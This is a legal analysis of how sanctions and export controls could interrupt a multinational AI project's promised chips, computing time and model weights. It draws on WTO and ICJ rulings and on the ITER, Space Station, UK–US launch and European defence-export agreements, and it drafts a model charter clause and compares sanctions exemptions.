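Under the test that emerged, a panel decides for itself whether there was an emergency, meaning armed conflict or the danger of it, a serious crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough. The panel also checks that the member acted during the emergency. The member may define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them more precisely the further the situation is from war. The measure must be a plausible way of protecting those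 interests, but the member decides whether it is necessary.

Russia met the test, although it had described the emergency mainly through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country. The panel called Russia's account of its interests "minimally satisfactory", but found this sufficient given the fighting on the border. The test is therefore much easier to meet for a state near a war than for one in a commercial dispute. In 2020, another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, but found that this could not plausibly justify its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster of Qatari sports channels.

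Neither side appealed the 2019 report, and the WTO adopted it that month. It formally binds only Russia and Ukraine, and *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a 2020 case note in the American Journal of International Law, points out that a later panel could depart from it. The note also warns that a broad reading of Article XXI's provision on supplying a military establishment could create a major loophole, since armies need a great many goods. Advanced chips would easily qualify under such a reading, because a government could argue that any large cluster in C indirectly supplies C's armed forces, without having to show an emergency.

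The United States has lost under this approach and refuses to accept it. According to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*, WTO members rarely invoked the exception for 70 years, until the first Trump administration used it to justify tariffs on steel and aluminium and a rule on labelling goods from Hong Kong. In December 2022, panels rejected the defence in both matters because they found no emergency serious enough to qualify. The United States answered that panels may not question what a member considers necessary for its security, according to the law firm Wiley's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports* (2023). Its representative said it "will not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels", according to The Vibes' *US appeals WTO verdicts on steel tariffs*.

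Those appeals went to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments. The WTO cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, so the 2022 rulings are not binding. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports that the United States blocked the appointments for the hundredth time in September 2026. The United States also appealed to the Appellate Body in February 2026 after losing a case over the Inflation Reduction Act, according to South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026), although its defence in that case concerned public morals.

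The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), published in March, proposes a binding interpretation of the WTO's security exception. Each member would decide for itself both whether an action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances exists, and a panel would only note that the member had invoked the exception. The United States argues that litigation over security is futile because no state will withdraw a measure that it thinks its security requires. Three quarters of WTO members must approve such an interpretation, and the General Council's October meeting ended without decisions on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

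South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, objects that the proposal would give industrial policy an immunity that most developing countries could not use. The panel's reading of the text seems to me legally better, but the American prediction about how states behave has mostly proved correct.

An earlier American paper, from December 2024, offered a compromise. According to IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), the Biden administration also wanted each state to judge its own security, but pointed injured members to "non-violation" claims, which seek to restore the balance of benefits without proof of a breach. The March 2026 paper does not mention this remedy. The remedy would suit an AI project, where A could judge its own security and still have to make up for what C lost.

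### The cases between Iran and the United States

The ICJ has ruled on a differently worded security exception, in the 1955 Treaty of Amity between Iran and the United States. The treaty protected each country's companies and trade, and it stayed in force after the 1979 revolution and the break in diplomatic relations a year later. Its exception covers measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests, without the words "which it considers", so the court can assess necessity itself.

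In 2016, Iran filed the first of two recent cases under the treaty, over frozen property. American legislation had allowed victims of attacks that they blamed on Iran to collect damages from Iranian assets, and a 2012 executive order had blocked all assets of the Iranian government and Iranian financial institutions within American reach. In *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023), the ICJ rejected the United States' security defence. The court allowed the United States some discretion but would not accept a bare assertion that the order was necessary, and it found that the United States had violated the treaty and owed compensation.

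Iran won only part of its case. The court held that it had no jurisdiction over 1.75 billion dollars belonging to Iran's central bank, by far the largest sum at stake, as Reuters' *World Court rules US illegally froze some Iranian assets* (2023) reported. The two governments then had two years to agree on compensation for the rest but failed. According to Fakti's *UN court sets deadlines for Iran and US to submit submissions* (2026), Iran's written case on the amount was due on 25 November 2026, and the United States has until 25 August 2027 to reply. The amount will therefore still be undecided more than four years after the ruling.

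The second case is closer to what would happen in an AI project, because it concerns sanctions on trade. Iran sued in 2018, after President Trump left the nuclear agreement and restored American sanctions. That October the court issued an interim order to keep the sanctions from affecting humanitarian goods and civil aviation safety. The order covered aircraft spare parts and the payments for them, so it dealt with the practical side of delivery as well as the formal ban.

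The United States responded by withdrawing from the treaty. The Algemeiner's *US to Challenge World Court's Jurisdiction in Iran Sanctions Case* explains that the withdrawal was not retroactive and did not end the case. In *Alleged Violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity* (2021), the ICJ confirmed that it could hear the dispute and treated the security exception as a possible defence to be weighed later. The case still appears to be awaiting a judgment on the merits.

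The two sets of cases show that if a drafter includes the words "which it considers" in the charter, a sanctioning member keeps wide discretion, even under the 2019 panel's approach. Without those words, the member has to prove necessity to a court, if the charter gives any court jurisdiction.

### Treaties and sanctions in national courts

International courts decide whether a state has met its international obligations, whereas a national court applies the law of its own country, which may rank a treaty above, level with or below an ordinary statute. In the United Kingdom, for example, a treaty creates no rights that a court can enforce until Parliament legislates to give it effect. A British judge would therefore apply the sanctions regulations and leave governments to resolve any conflict with the charter.

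In the United States, treaties and federal statutes have equal rank, and courts apply the later one when they conflict. Congress can therefore override a treaty, including the UN Charter, in domestic law by passing a new statute, but the country remains bound under international law. In 1971 Congress allowed imports of chrome from Rhodesia despite a binding Security Council embargo. A federal appeals court held in *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972) that Congress had the power to do this, even in breach of the country's treaty obligations.

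American judges try to avoid such conflicts by preferring, when a statute is ambiguous, the reading that keeps the country within its treaties. In 1987 Congress banned the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) from keeping offices in the United States. A judge in New York refused to close the PLO's mission to the UN because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to violate the country's headquarters agreement with the UN. An AI project with a site in the United States could use the same argument against a vaguely worded law, but the argument would fail against a clear one.

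A charter signed in 2028 might not prevail over the main American laws on sanctions and export controls, even though those laws date from 1977 and 2018. Many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Medellín v. Texas* in 2008. The Court accepted that an ICJ judgment bound the United States internationally, but held that Texas could ignore it. Even if the charter did take direct effect, Congress could override it in American courts by passing a new sanctions act the next year. Members that want protection in those courts need Congress to write it into a statute and not later repeal or override it.

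The later-statute rule also helped Iran at the ICJ. A state that sues on behalf of its companies usually has to show that they first tried the local courts. In the 2023 judgment, the ICJ excused the Iranian companies from this requirement because American courts would have given the newer statutes priority over the treaty, so the companies had no reasonable prospect of success.

EU law gives treaties a higher rank, but only those that the EU has concluded. Such treaties bind its institutions and prevail over its regulations, including sanctions regulations, if their terms are clear enough for a court to apply. The Russian oil company Rosneft challenged the EU's 2014 sanctions, arguing that they violated the EU's partnership agreement with Russia. In 2017 the Court of Justice found that the agreement's security exception covered the sanctions, and that events in a country bordering the EU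 could justify such measures.

A charter that France and Poland signed without the EU would be weaker. EU sanctions regulations apply directly in every member state and prevail over conflicting national law. EU law protects some agreements that a state made with non-EU countries before it joined, but not new ones. If the EU sanctioned a partner in the project, France would have to stop deliveries to that partner, even though the charter would still require them. Having the EU or Euratom join the charter would reduce this risk, because the body that adopts or implements the restrictions would also be bound by the charter.

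The EU's courts can strike down EU measures that implement Security Council sanctions. In *Kadi* (2008), the Court of Justice annulled an asset freeze based on a UN listing, because the EU had given the listed man no chance to defend himself. The Security Council's decision still bound the member states under international law.

### Blocking laws

Some governments forbid companies to obey another government's sanctions. The EU Blocking Statute of 1996 does this for a list of American laws, now mainly on Cuba and Iran. European companies may not comply with these laws unless the European Commission permits it because disobeying would seriously harm them. They can recover damages from anyone whose compliance causes them losses. EU courts do not recognise foreign judgments that enforce the listed laws.

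A company that does business in both Europe and the United States then risks penalties whichever law it obeys. Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States, cut off the phone and internet lines of the German branch of Bank Melli Iran in 2018. The bank sued, and in 2021 the Court of Justice held that a company may end a contract without giving reasons, but that if the evidence suggests it acted to comply with American sanctions, the company must prove otherwise. The court also told the German court to weigh the losses Telekom would face if it continued the service. Many firms withdraw quietly and cite commercial reasons.

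The statute would not protect an AI project today, because its list does not include the American export controls on chips. The Commission could propose adding them. Even then, a data-centre operator in Finland that ignored those controls might comply with EU law but lose its supply of chips.

China's rules are broader and newer. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law dates from 2021, and in April 2026 the government issued two further sets of regulations. According to Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), these target foreign export controls as well as sanctions, and even some decisions to reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) gives the official definition of such jurisdiction, which covers foreign measures that violate international law and harm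 the interests of China or its citizens and organisations. The government can place offenders on a "malicious entity list", and injured parties can sue, according to China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations to Systematize Framework Against Foreign Extraterritorial Overreach* (2026).

On 2 May 2026 China's commerce ministry used its older blocking rules to issue the first formal order against American measures, according to the law firm Fangda Partners. A company that maintains the project's machines and has a Chinese subsidiary now risks penalties and lawsuits in China if it cuts off a Chinese member to satisfy Washington, and risks losing its American chips if it keeps serving that member. The charter cannot resolve this conflict, because the company is not a party to it and both governments can reach the company's assets.

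### A's sanctions on C

How A's sanctions fare depends on why A imposed them. The table assumes that C has kept all its promises under the charter.

| A's possible ground | C has invaded a neighbour outside the project | A and C are in a trade dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council sanctions | Prevail over the charter if the Council adopts them | Very unlikely to exist |
| Security exception worded like GATT's, if the charter has one | Probably succeeds | Fails under the 2019 panel's test; succeeds if A is the only judge |
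| Material breach (Article 60) | Fails, because C did not break the charter | Fails |
| Countermeasures | Disputed, because the neighbour is the injured state | Possible only if C has broken an obligation to A |
| Changed circumstances (Article 62) | Weak | Fails |

If no ground succeeds, A must resume performance and compensate C for the computing time and weights C has missed. A court inside A would very likely still apply the sanctions, so C would have a claim for money but no access to the machines.

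B is in a worse position than A, because the chips are on its territory. It has promised C computing time and has no dispute with C, but A's export-control law may forbid the data centre to provide that time. B cannot plead either A's law or its own as an excuse. It also cannot claim that performance is impossible, because the machines still run and B could let C use them and accept A's penalties. If B obeys A's law, it therefore breaks its promise to C, unless the charter provides for this case.

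## Drafting the charter's clause on national export controls

A clause in the charter could excuse B when A's law stops B from delivering, and specify what B or A must do in return. Negotiators of other joint projects have written several such clauses, which differ mainly in how far they limit the national office that decides on export licences.

### ITER's single sentence

ITER's seven members dealt with national export controls in one sentence. Under Article 20 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), nothing requires them to transfer "material, equipment or technology contrary to national export control or related laws". The sentence is the fifth paragraph of an article on peaceful uses, so the negotiators were probably thinking more of nuclear weapons than of political sanctions. It also covers laws adopted after 2006, so a member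 can rely on a control it adopted yesterday. That member need not give notice or reasons, or offer a replacement. Under the fourth paragraph, the others can only ask it to consult them.

Such a clause favours whoever holds technology that the others need. In ITER every member holds some, so the clause is less dangerous than it looks. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), members were to provide more than 80 per cent of the construction resources in kind, and the negotiators divided the components into about 90 packages spread over all seven members. A member that withheld its component would delay a machine it was also paying for. Members of an AI project depend on each other less. One site supplies the computing time, and A could cut C off without losing any of its own.

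Conversely, Article 6 of the ITER agreement lets the ITER Council propose items for international control lists by unanimous decision. A similar power could be useful to an AI project that had trained a dangerous model and wanted its members to control it.

### Blocked payments and barred staff

ITER's members also contribute cash and lend staff, and sanctions often block both. Article 20 probably doesn't excuse a member that withholds either. Sanctions regulations may well count as "related laws", but even then the article excuses a member only from transferring material, equipment or technology, which doesn't cover a bank transfer.

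ITER's *Agreement on the privileges and immunities*, which six of the seven members signed on the same day, supports this reading. It frees ITER's imports and exports from national restrictions, except those consistent with Article 20, and the rule on publications has a similar exception. The rules on money and staff do not mention Article 20. ITER may hold any kind of funds and spend them freely for its purposes, and it need only give "due regard" to members' representations where this does not harm its own interests. The parties must take all appropriate measures to help staff enter and stay. The negotiators probably left the exception out of these two rules on purpose, since they included it for goods and publications.

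The argument is weaker against the United States, which did not sign this second agreement and grants ITER its immunities under an American statute. But the Vienna Convention allows an interpreter to consider an instrument that only some parties made, if the others accepted it as related to the treaty. According to the European Commission, all the parties jointly declared that the United States would use its own law and the rest would use the agreement. That declaration comes close to acceptance.

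Staff are a mixed case because a post and a salary are not technology, but much of what an engineer learns at work is. A host could admit an engineer from a sanctioned member and still rely on Article 20 to withhold controlled designs, which would leave the engineer unable to do much of the job.

Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom later addressed money expressly in the convention they signed in December 2023 for their joint combat aircraft, the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). The *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lets the programme's agency hold and move funds "subject to sanctions administered by one or more of the Parties", so one member's sanctions are enough to restrict a payment. The host must still help the agency's staff enter the country whatever their nationality, with no exception for sanctions.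 The drafters of an AI charter would do well to name money and staff expressly, because a member that blocks them under a clause like ITER's may have no excuse, and the member that loses them has no procedure to follow.

### The Space Station's duty to transfer

Under Article 19 of the International Space Station agreement, which the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces, each partner "shall transfer all technical data and goods considered to be necessary" for its responsibilities. Both parties to a transfer must consider it necessary, so the sender has a say before its national law is considered. There is also an exception for transfers that would contravene a state's national laws or regulations. This exception is wider than ITER's because it isn't confined to export controls and related laws.

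In return, each partner must handle the others' requests "expeditiously", though for transfers between companies the partners promise only their best efforts. The article sets no deadline and does not require partners to give reasons for a refusal, so a partner that waits a year for an answer would struggle to prove a breach.

Article 19 is more useful on what happens after a transfer. According to *Article 19 Exchange of Data and Goods*, published by the Japanese space agency JAXA, the sender marks items that need protection under export controls with a notice. The notice can limit their use to the receiving agency's work on the station and forbid the agency to pass them on without written permission. Data about interfaces, integration and safety normally move without these restrictions, presumably because every partner needs the modules to fit together, but national law can still block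 such data. The duty to protect marked items continues after a partner leaves.

Most of this benefits the sender, although the receiver at least knows what it may do with each item. Another rule would suit an AI project that the EU or Euratom had joined. Unless the sender specifies otherwise, a transfer to the European Space Agency counts as meant for all the European partner states and the agency's station contractors, so the sender has to be content with all of them receiving it.

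The partners wrote separate rules for money and people. They help staff cross borders, subject to national law. The partners' financial obligations depend on each government's budget, and a partner with funding problems must notify and consult the others. They try to keep payments between them low by exchanging services, and each may sell or barter its share of the station's use. Similar financial rules would help an AI project, since exchanging services would leave fewer payments for banks to block, and a member that lost its access might sell its computing time to another.

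### Licensing conditions agreed in advance

The clauses for ITER and the Space Station place no new limits on the licensing office. The United Kingdom and the United States went a little further in 2020, in a treaty on launching American rockets and satellites from British spaceports. Because rocket technology is also missile technology, the United States wanted to control it on British soil. In the UK Government's *Agreement in the form of an Exchange of Notes* (2020), the United States declares its "intention" to approve the necessary licences, but keeps its authority to take any action on them that is consistent with its laws, regulations and policies. The UK Government's *UK-US Technology Safeguards Agreement (TSA) for Spaceflight Activities*, a guide for companies last updated in February 2021, says that each export still needs American permission. At the time of that update, the British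 government expected the treaty to take effect later in 2021.

The treaty requires both governments to approve a plan for controlling access to the hardware before any of it arrives. The spaceport sets aside "segregated areas", which normally only people authorised by the United States may enter, using badges issued by the American side. American officials may inspect their technology there at any time. Britain also agreed not to launch foreign spacecraft or rockets for countries under UN sanctions, or for any whose government either party considers a repeated supporter of terrorism. The United States can therefore exclude some of the spaceport's customers on its own.

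Once a licence exists, the United States must use its best efforts to keep it in force until the launch is complete. If it suspends or revokes the licence, it must promptly notify the British government and explain why. After a revocation, Britain must help return the hardware. Either side can end the treaty with a year's notice, but the rules on security, disclosure and return continue to apply.

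The supplier gets most of the protection and gives up almost nothing. The host gets business it might not otherwise have had, because a licensing officer who already knows the safeguards has fewer reasons to refuse a licence. An AI project could set up a similar segregated area inside a data centre, with staff approved by A controlling access to the most sensitive machines, though some partners would reasonably question how joint such a project was.

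### Limits on blocking a partner's exports

In a joint weapons programme, any government whose industry made a part may be able to stop a partner from selling the finished product. In September 2021, France, Germany and Spain agreed to limit this power. Their agreement entered into force in June 2022, and the United Kingdom joined on 5 December 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls*.

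Under the UK Government's *Agreement on defence export controls*, a partner in a programme run jointly by governments "shall not oppose" another partner's export to an outsider unless, exceptionally, the export would compromise its own direct interests or national security. It has at most two months to announce its opposition. The partners must then consult at a high level, and the objecting partner must make every effort to propose an alternative. Joint projects between companies get similar protection once the governments have recognised them, but without the duty to propose an alternative.

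For parts that fall outside these joint projects, the agreement requires a country to license its parts without delay if they make up less than 20 per cent of the value of a finished system, subject to the same exception for exceptional situations. Maintenance, spare parts, training and repairs do not count towards the value, and the rule excludes some goods, including missiles, ammunition and engines for combat aircraft. The main article refers to a share "below" the threshold, while an annex refers to one that "does not exceed" it, so a share of exactly 20 per cent qualifies under the annex but not under the main article. C pays exactly 20 per cent of the AI project's budget, so if the charter tied veto rights to payments, the same inconsistency could leave it unclear whether C had a veto.

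A value threshold would be hard to use in an AI project. The chip maker's country would contribute far more than a fifth of a data centre's value through the chips alone, and nobody can split a set of weights into parts and price each one.

The agreement mainly favours the partner that wants to export over one that is more cautious about customers. The exporting state can still refuse a licence for the finished product. The agreement covers only goods on the EU's common military list, so it leaves out most AI chips, which are controlled as dual-use items. A state can leave with six months' notice, but must still honour the agreement for licences that exporters requested before its departure took effect.

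National officials keep a good deal of discretion. The UK Government's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2025) describes an "expectation" that signatories will consider joint exports favourably. Under the UK Government's *Guidance on Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2026), British officials still assess each application against national criteria, though they will not normally refuse one that falls under the agreement. Exporters have to begin the intended end use field with the word "URGENT" and name the relevant article, or officials will process the application as a standard one.

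Britain put part of its promise into effect in September 2026, when the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2026/19* (2026) announced an open general licence that lets registered exporters ship parts worth up to 20 per cent of a system without applying each time. The notice also updated an open licence for GCAP, whose convention commits members only to support transfers between them "to the maximum extent possible" within their laws. A vague promise with a standing licence is probably more useful to an exporter than a firm promise that still requires an application for each shipment.

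| | Promise about transfers | Time limit | Reasons for refusal | After a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | None where national law forbids the transfer | None | None, only consultation | Existing rights and duties continue |
| Space Station | To transfer what both sides consider necessary, if the law allows | "Expeditiously" | None | Marked items stay protected |
| UK–US launches | An intention to license | None for granting a licence | Required on suspension or revocation | Security and return rules continue |
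| European defence exports | Not to oppose, except in exceptional situations | Two months to object | Partners share their analyses | Pending applications stay protected |

### Whether a full carve-out empties the promise

The objection to a clause like ITER's is that A writes the law that excuses A. C pays 2 billion dollars a year for its share of the computing time, but it is legally entitled only to what A chooses to permit at any given time. C also carries the whole risk that A will change its mind, since it has no right to a refund.

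Defenders of the full carve-out reply that no supplier state would sign without one. The treaties support this claim for the United States, which joined the agreements on ITER, the Space Station and British launches but kept its freedom to refuse exports in all three, even to a very close ally. The four European states accepted tighter limits, but they are allies with large arms industries, and each gains when the others limit their refusals. A state that supplies nearly all the chips would gain much less from such an agreement.

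The defenders are right that a supplier will insist on being able to refuse. But a state can control its exports without keeping its partner's money, and the defenders don't explain why refusal should cost it nothing. None of these treaties makes a state pay for a lawful refusal, although the European duty to look for alternatives is a small step in that direction. An AI charter that required payment would be new, and A's negotiators would probably resist that requirement more than anything else in the clause.

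Country A could object that putting a price on sanctions makes them most expensive when they are most justified. If country C has invaded a neighbour, no parliament in A will vote to compensate C. The drafters can answer much of this objection by reducing what C owes instead of making A pay C.

### A model clause for an AI project

The clause begins with a list, so that the members know at signature which of their promises already depend on a licence.

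> 1. Annex 1 lists the chips, spare parts, computing time, model weights, know-how, payments and staff posts that the members promise one another, and any licence each item requires at signature. The Council may update the annex by unanimous vote.

The list belongs in an annex because chips change quickly. Every ITER member must ratify an amendment to the main ITER agreement, and under a similar rule a chip could be obsolete before the charter was updated. The drafters should describe items by function as well as by product name, and should include licences from states outside the project, such as the United States if all the members are European.

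> 2. The member responsible for a delivery shall ensure that the exporter applies for any licence within 14 days of a request. Each member whose law requires the licence shall support the application. If the responsible member has complied with this paragraph, it need not deliver while the exporter lacks the licence.

This paragraph excuses B if its data centre applies to A's licensing office for permission to keep serving C and A refuses. If B switches C off without applying, because it fears A's penalties, it breaks the charter. The excuse is therefore narrower than ITER's, which requires nothing of the member that relies on it. A's own duty to support the application would at least oblige the ministry that runs A's part of the project to tell the licensing office, in writing, why the transfer matters.

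> 3. The licensing member shall decide within 60 days, or within 10 days for spare parts and safety information. The members shall treat a failure to decide by the deadline as a refusal.

Sixty days is close to the European limit of two months, but that is too long to wait for a cluster's parts. Silence could instead count as approval. Großwald's *European Parliament Adopts the Defence Readiness Omnibus* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Parliament voted for a rule that gives defence plants their permits by default if the authorities miss a deadline of 42 working days. An export charter can't easily copy this, because an engineer who shipped chips when A's office had not replied could still go to prison in A, unless A's own law contained the same rule. Treating silence as refusal at least gives C a date from which it can claim a substitute.

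> 4. A member that refuses, suspends or revokes a licence shall state within 10 days which item, recipient or use concerns it, and which safeguard would meet the concern. It need not disclose classified information.

The UK–US treaty already requires a government to give reasons when it withdraws a licence, and this paragraph extends that duty to a first refusal. According to Anthropic, the June 2026 letter lacked such details. A would also have to name a safeguard that would be enough, or say that none would be. For example, A might refuse to let chips go to C's own laboratory but allow C's researchers to use them in a segregated area at B's site.

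> 5. The refusing member shall offer a lawful substitute of equal value within 30 days. Until the affected member receives the substitute, its payments shall fall in proportion to what it is denied. The other members may first buy the unused share. The refusing member shall pay for whatever they do not buy, and the project shall use that part in common.

Computing time can replace chips, and the right to run a model can partly replace a copy of its weights. If A bans all dealings with C, there is no lawful substitute, and C's payments fall by about $167 million for each month it lacks access. If C has already paid for the year and loses access at the end of June, it has a $1 billion credit. An asset freeze may forbid a refund, so the project would hold the money in a separate account until the law allowed payment.

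The project meanwhile loses a fifth of its budget. If A filled the gap and took over C's computing time, A would benefit from its own sanctions, so B and D are offered C's share first. If they divided that 20 per cent in proportion to their current payments, B would gain 15 percentage points for 1.5 billion dollars a year and D would gain 5 for 500 million. D's payments would rise by half, so it might well decline. A would then pay for whatever B and D didn't take, and the project would use that computing time for common work such as safety testing.

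> 6. A control adopted after signature excuses a member only if it protects that member's essential security interests. The member shall give notice of the control by the day it takes effect. After twelve months without delivery, the affected member may leave, in which case it owes nothing further and recovers its unused payments.

The drafters could try to freeze the law instead, so that no later control counted as an excuse. A would almost certainly refuse to sign. Paragraph 6 allows new controls for security but not for commercial advantage. If A cut C off in a tariff dispute, A would break the charter and owe compensation. If C had invaded a neighbour, A would probably be excused, and C's payments would fall. UN sanctions need no mention, because they prevail over the charter. Somebody has to judge which kind of control A has adopted. A could avoid a ruling under a dispute procedure like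 ITER's, where arbitration needs both sides' consent.

The right to leave matters because, under rules like ITER's, C could spend years paying for machines it was not allowed to use. An ITER member could not give notice of withdrawal during the agreement's first ten years, and a member that leaves still owes its contribution to the construction cost.

### Testing the clause on model weights

The six paragraphs work reasonably well for anything a member delivers continuously, such as computing time, but badly for model weights. Suppose the project finishes a model in year two and each member receives its copy, as the charter promises. If A sanctions C a year later, A can stop C from receiving the next model, but C still has the last one. A duty to return it, like Britain's duty to help send American rockets home, would achieve little because C could return one copy and keep another. The Space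 Station's rules on marked items would still formally bind C, but C would have little reason to respect them.

A therefore has to decide before anyone copies the weights. But if it waits until training ends, C may have paid for a model it will never receive, so the licence application has to come earlier.

> 7. The members shall seek licences for a model's weights before training begins. A member that will not receive a copy may decline to pay for that training. The weights shall stay in a segregated area at the host's site until the licences are in force, and every member may run the model there. Conditions marked on a copy also apply to models derived from it, and continue to bind a holder that leaves the project.

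A cannot know how dangerous an unfinished model will be, so it would probably make the licence conditional on tests after training. If the model failed them, C would have paid for a copy but received only the right to run the model, and paragraph 5 would reduce its payments by the difference in value. The members should agree on a method for estimating that difference before they need it.

A wrong refusal is also much easier to correct than a wrong release, because A can hand over the weights a month later but can never undo a release. A therefore has good reason to refuse a copy when in doubt. C has an equally good reason to insist on one, because A can cut off access to the segregated area in an evening, and a copy is the only benefit that later sanctions cannot take away.

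The members could divide the risk by keeping each model in the segregated area for its first year and then giving every member a copy, unless A had shown a specific danger by then. The project would probably have trained a better model by that time, so A would be giving up less. If A imposed sanctions at the start of year three, C would lose the newest models but keep those the project had finished in year one.

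## Securing an exemption in sanctions and export-control law

Deliveries to C can continue under A's sanctions only if A's law exempts the project. The drafters of an AI project can model their exemption on those that lawmakers have written for civil nuclear work and space projects. These exemptions differ in who decides whether a transaction qualifies and who is responsible for a mistake.

### Who decides and who bears the risk

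EU sanctions law has exceptions, which apply automatically, and derogations, which apply only after a national authority authorises the transaction. According to Grigolli and Piacentini's 2023 paper, *The Role of Nuclear Activities for Civil Purposes*, a company that relies on an exception must interpret the regulation itself and faces penalties if it gets this wrong, even if it followed official guidance. They add that a company seeking a derogation must first persuade the authority, but that an authorisation then removes nearly all of its risk, provided that it gave correct information.

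Germany's export-control office can issue a "comfort letter" confirming that a transaction complies with the EU regulation, and its Swiss counterpart can do the same under Switzerland's similar rules. Italian authorities cannot issue such letters. A German supplier can therefore rely on an EU exception more safely than an Italian supplier can, although the same regulation applies to both.

In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes general licences that anyone who meets the terms may use without applying. It also grants specific licences, each of which allows one applicant to carry out a described transaction. Some statutes let the president waive sanctions altogether.

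| | Who decides that a transaction qualifies | Who bears the risk of a mistake | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU exception | The company | The company | The Council amends the regulation |
| EU derogation | A national authority | Mostly the authority, if the company's information was correct | The authorisation expires, or the Council removes the derogation |
| US general licence | The company | The company | It expires, or OFAC replaces or revokes it |
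| US specific licence | OFAC | Mostly OFAC, if the applicant's information was correct | It expires, or OFAC revokes it |
| US waiver | The president | Anyone with business under way when it ends | The president withdraws it |

### Civil nuclear work in Regulation 833/2014

*Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2014) contains most of the EU's trade restrictions against Russia. As it stood in June 2023, its definition of "energy sector" excluded civil nuclear activities, so the ban on new investment in Russia's energy sector did not apply to a nuclear plant, and nobody needed permission.

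Most of the other protection came from derogations, as Grigolli and Piacentini found when they compared the articles.

| Articles | What they restrict | Form of the exemption | Covers research cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2a | Sending dual-use goods and other listed technology to Russia | Derogation | Yes |
| 3k | Sending listed industrial goods, such as pumps and valves, to Russia | Derogation | Yes |
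| 3g and 3i | Importing listed goods from Russia | Derogation | Yes |
| 3ea | Admitting Russian-flagged ships to EU ports | Derogation | No |
| 5k | Public contracts with Russian suppliers | Derogation | Yes |
| 5l | Public support for bodies that the Russian state owns or controls | Exception | Yes |
| 5n | Professional services for Russian entities | Derogation | Yes |

None of the quoted passages names ITER, so any exemption for it depends on general wording, above all the phrase "civil nuclear cooperation, in particular in the field of research and development". ITER fits that phrase well, since it is a research project among governments and France licenses it as a nuclear installation. Several articles also exempt the continued construction of civil nuclear facilities, which suits ITER because the reactor is unfinished.

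The wording varies between articles. Under Articles 2 and 2a the goods must be "intended" for the nuclear work, while under Article 3k the transaction must be "necessary" for it, which is harder to show if another supplier could meet the same need. The exemption in Article 3ea is narrower still, covering ships that carry nuclear fuel and goods "strictly necessary for the functioning of civil nuclear capabilities". A reactor under construction is not yet functioning, so an authority could approve the import of a component and still have to turn away the Russian ship carrying it.

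Grigolli and Piacentini mainly criticise the regulation for never defining "civil nuclear capabilities", the term on which most of these exemptions depend. If a European firm sends engineering documents for a civil power plant to Russia, for example, almost nothing can ensure that the recipients will not use them for other purposes, and the regulation doesn't specify how much doubt is acceptable. They warn that companies and authorities will block useful work if they read the exemptions too narrowly, and help weapons programmes if they read them too broadly.

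Their second example is weaker. They write that a company might assume a Russian institute of experimental physics is civilian, although the regulation lists it as a military end user. The institute designs nuclear weapons, so the listing is unsurprising. But the example shows that a project should name its partner institutes in the exemption, because a company can't tell from an institute's field whether it is allowed to deal with that institute.

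The Council has amended the regulation many times since 2023, including in its 20th sanctions package in April 2026. Arendt's *EU adopts 21st package of restrictive measures against Russia* records another amendment on 23 July 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026) announced trade restrictions on 15 more Russian entities on 25 November. The 2023 text is therefore a guide to drafting, but before shipping anything, a supplier to ITER would have to check every relevant article in the current version and whether that version now names ITER.

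Asset freezes fall under a separate law, Regulation 269/2014, which has no general exemption for civil nuclear work. None was needed in 2023, because the Council had frozen the assets of 1,499 individuals and 209 entities but had not listed anyone for involvement in Russia's civil nuclear programme. This protected the sector, but gave no one a right to rely on the Council continuing to do so. The July 2026 package alone added 218 listings, and listing a single partner institute could block work that the trade rules still allow.

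### General License 115

The United States used a general licence instead. On 21 November 2024 it sanctioned Gazprombank, a Russian bank that handled many energy payments. On 18 December OFAC issued General License 115 to let certain civil nuclear payments continue. OFAC replaced it on 10 January 2025 with *General License No. 115A*, valid until 30 June, and later renewed the authorisation until 19 December 2025 in *General License No. 115B* (2025).

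General License 115B is no longer in force, so a bank asked to make such a payment in December 2026 would have to check whether a later version is in force and covers it and, if not, apply for a specific licence. Even when OFAC did renew the licence, it signed 115B on a Friday morning, less than three days before 115A was due to expire.

Each version of the licence covered transactions with eleven named Russian financial institutions, subsidiaries in which they held at least half, and Russia's central bank. The transactions had to be "solely to maintain or support" civil nuclear projects begun before 21 November 2024. ITER meets the cut-off because its members signed their agreement in 2006. It also seems to count as a civil nuclear project, although the licence's title refers to nuclear energy and ITER will not supply any electricity. A payment for an ITER component would probably have qualified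 while the licence lasted, but a payment that also covered something else would not.

The licence did not cover other sanctioned persons. If the United States had blocked the institute that made the component, permission to deal with its bank would not have been enough.

In January 2025, under President Biden, OFAC expressly excluded Paks II, a nuclear plant that Russia is building in Hungary, from the licence. In June, under President Trump, it dropped that exclusion and changed little else except the expiry date. The project thus gained access to the payments without having to change, and another project could lose access just as easily.

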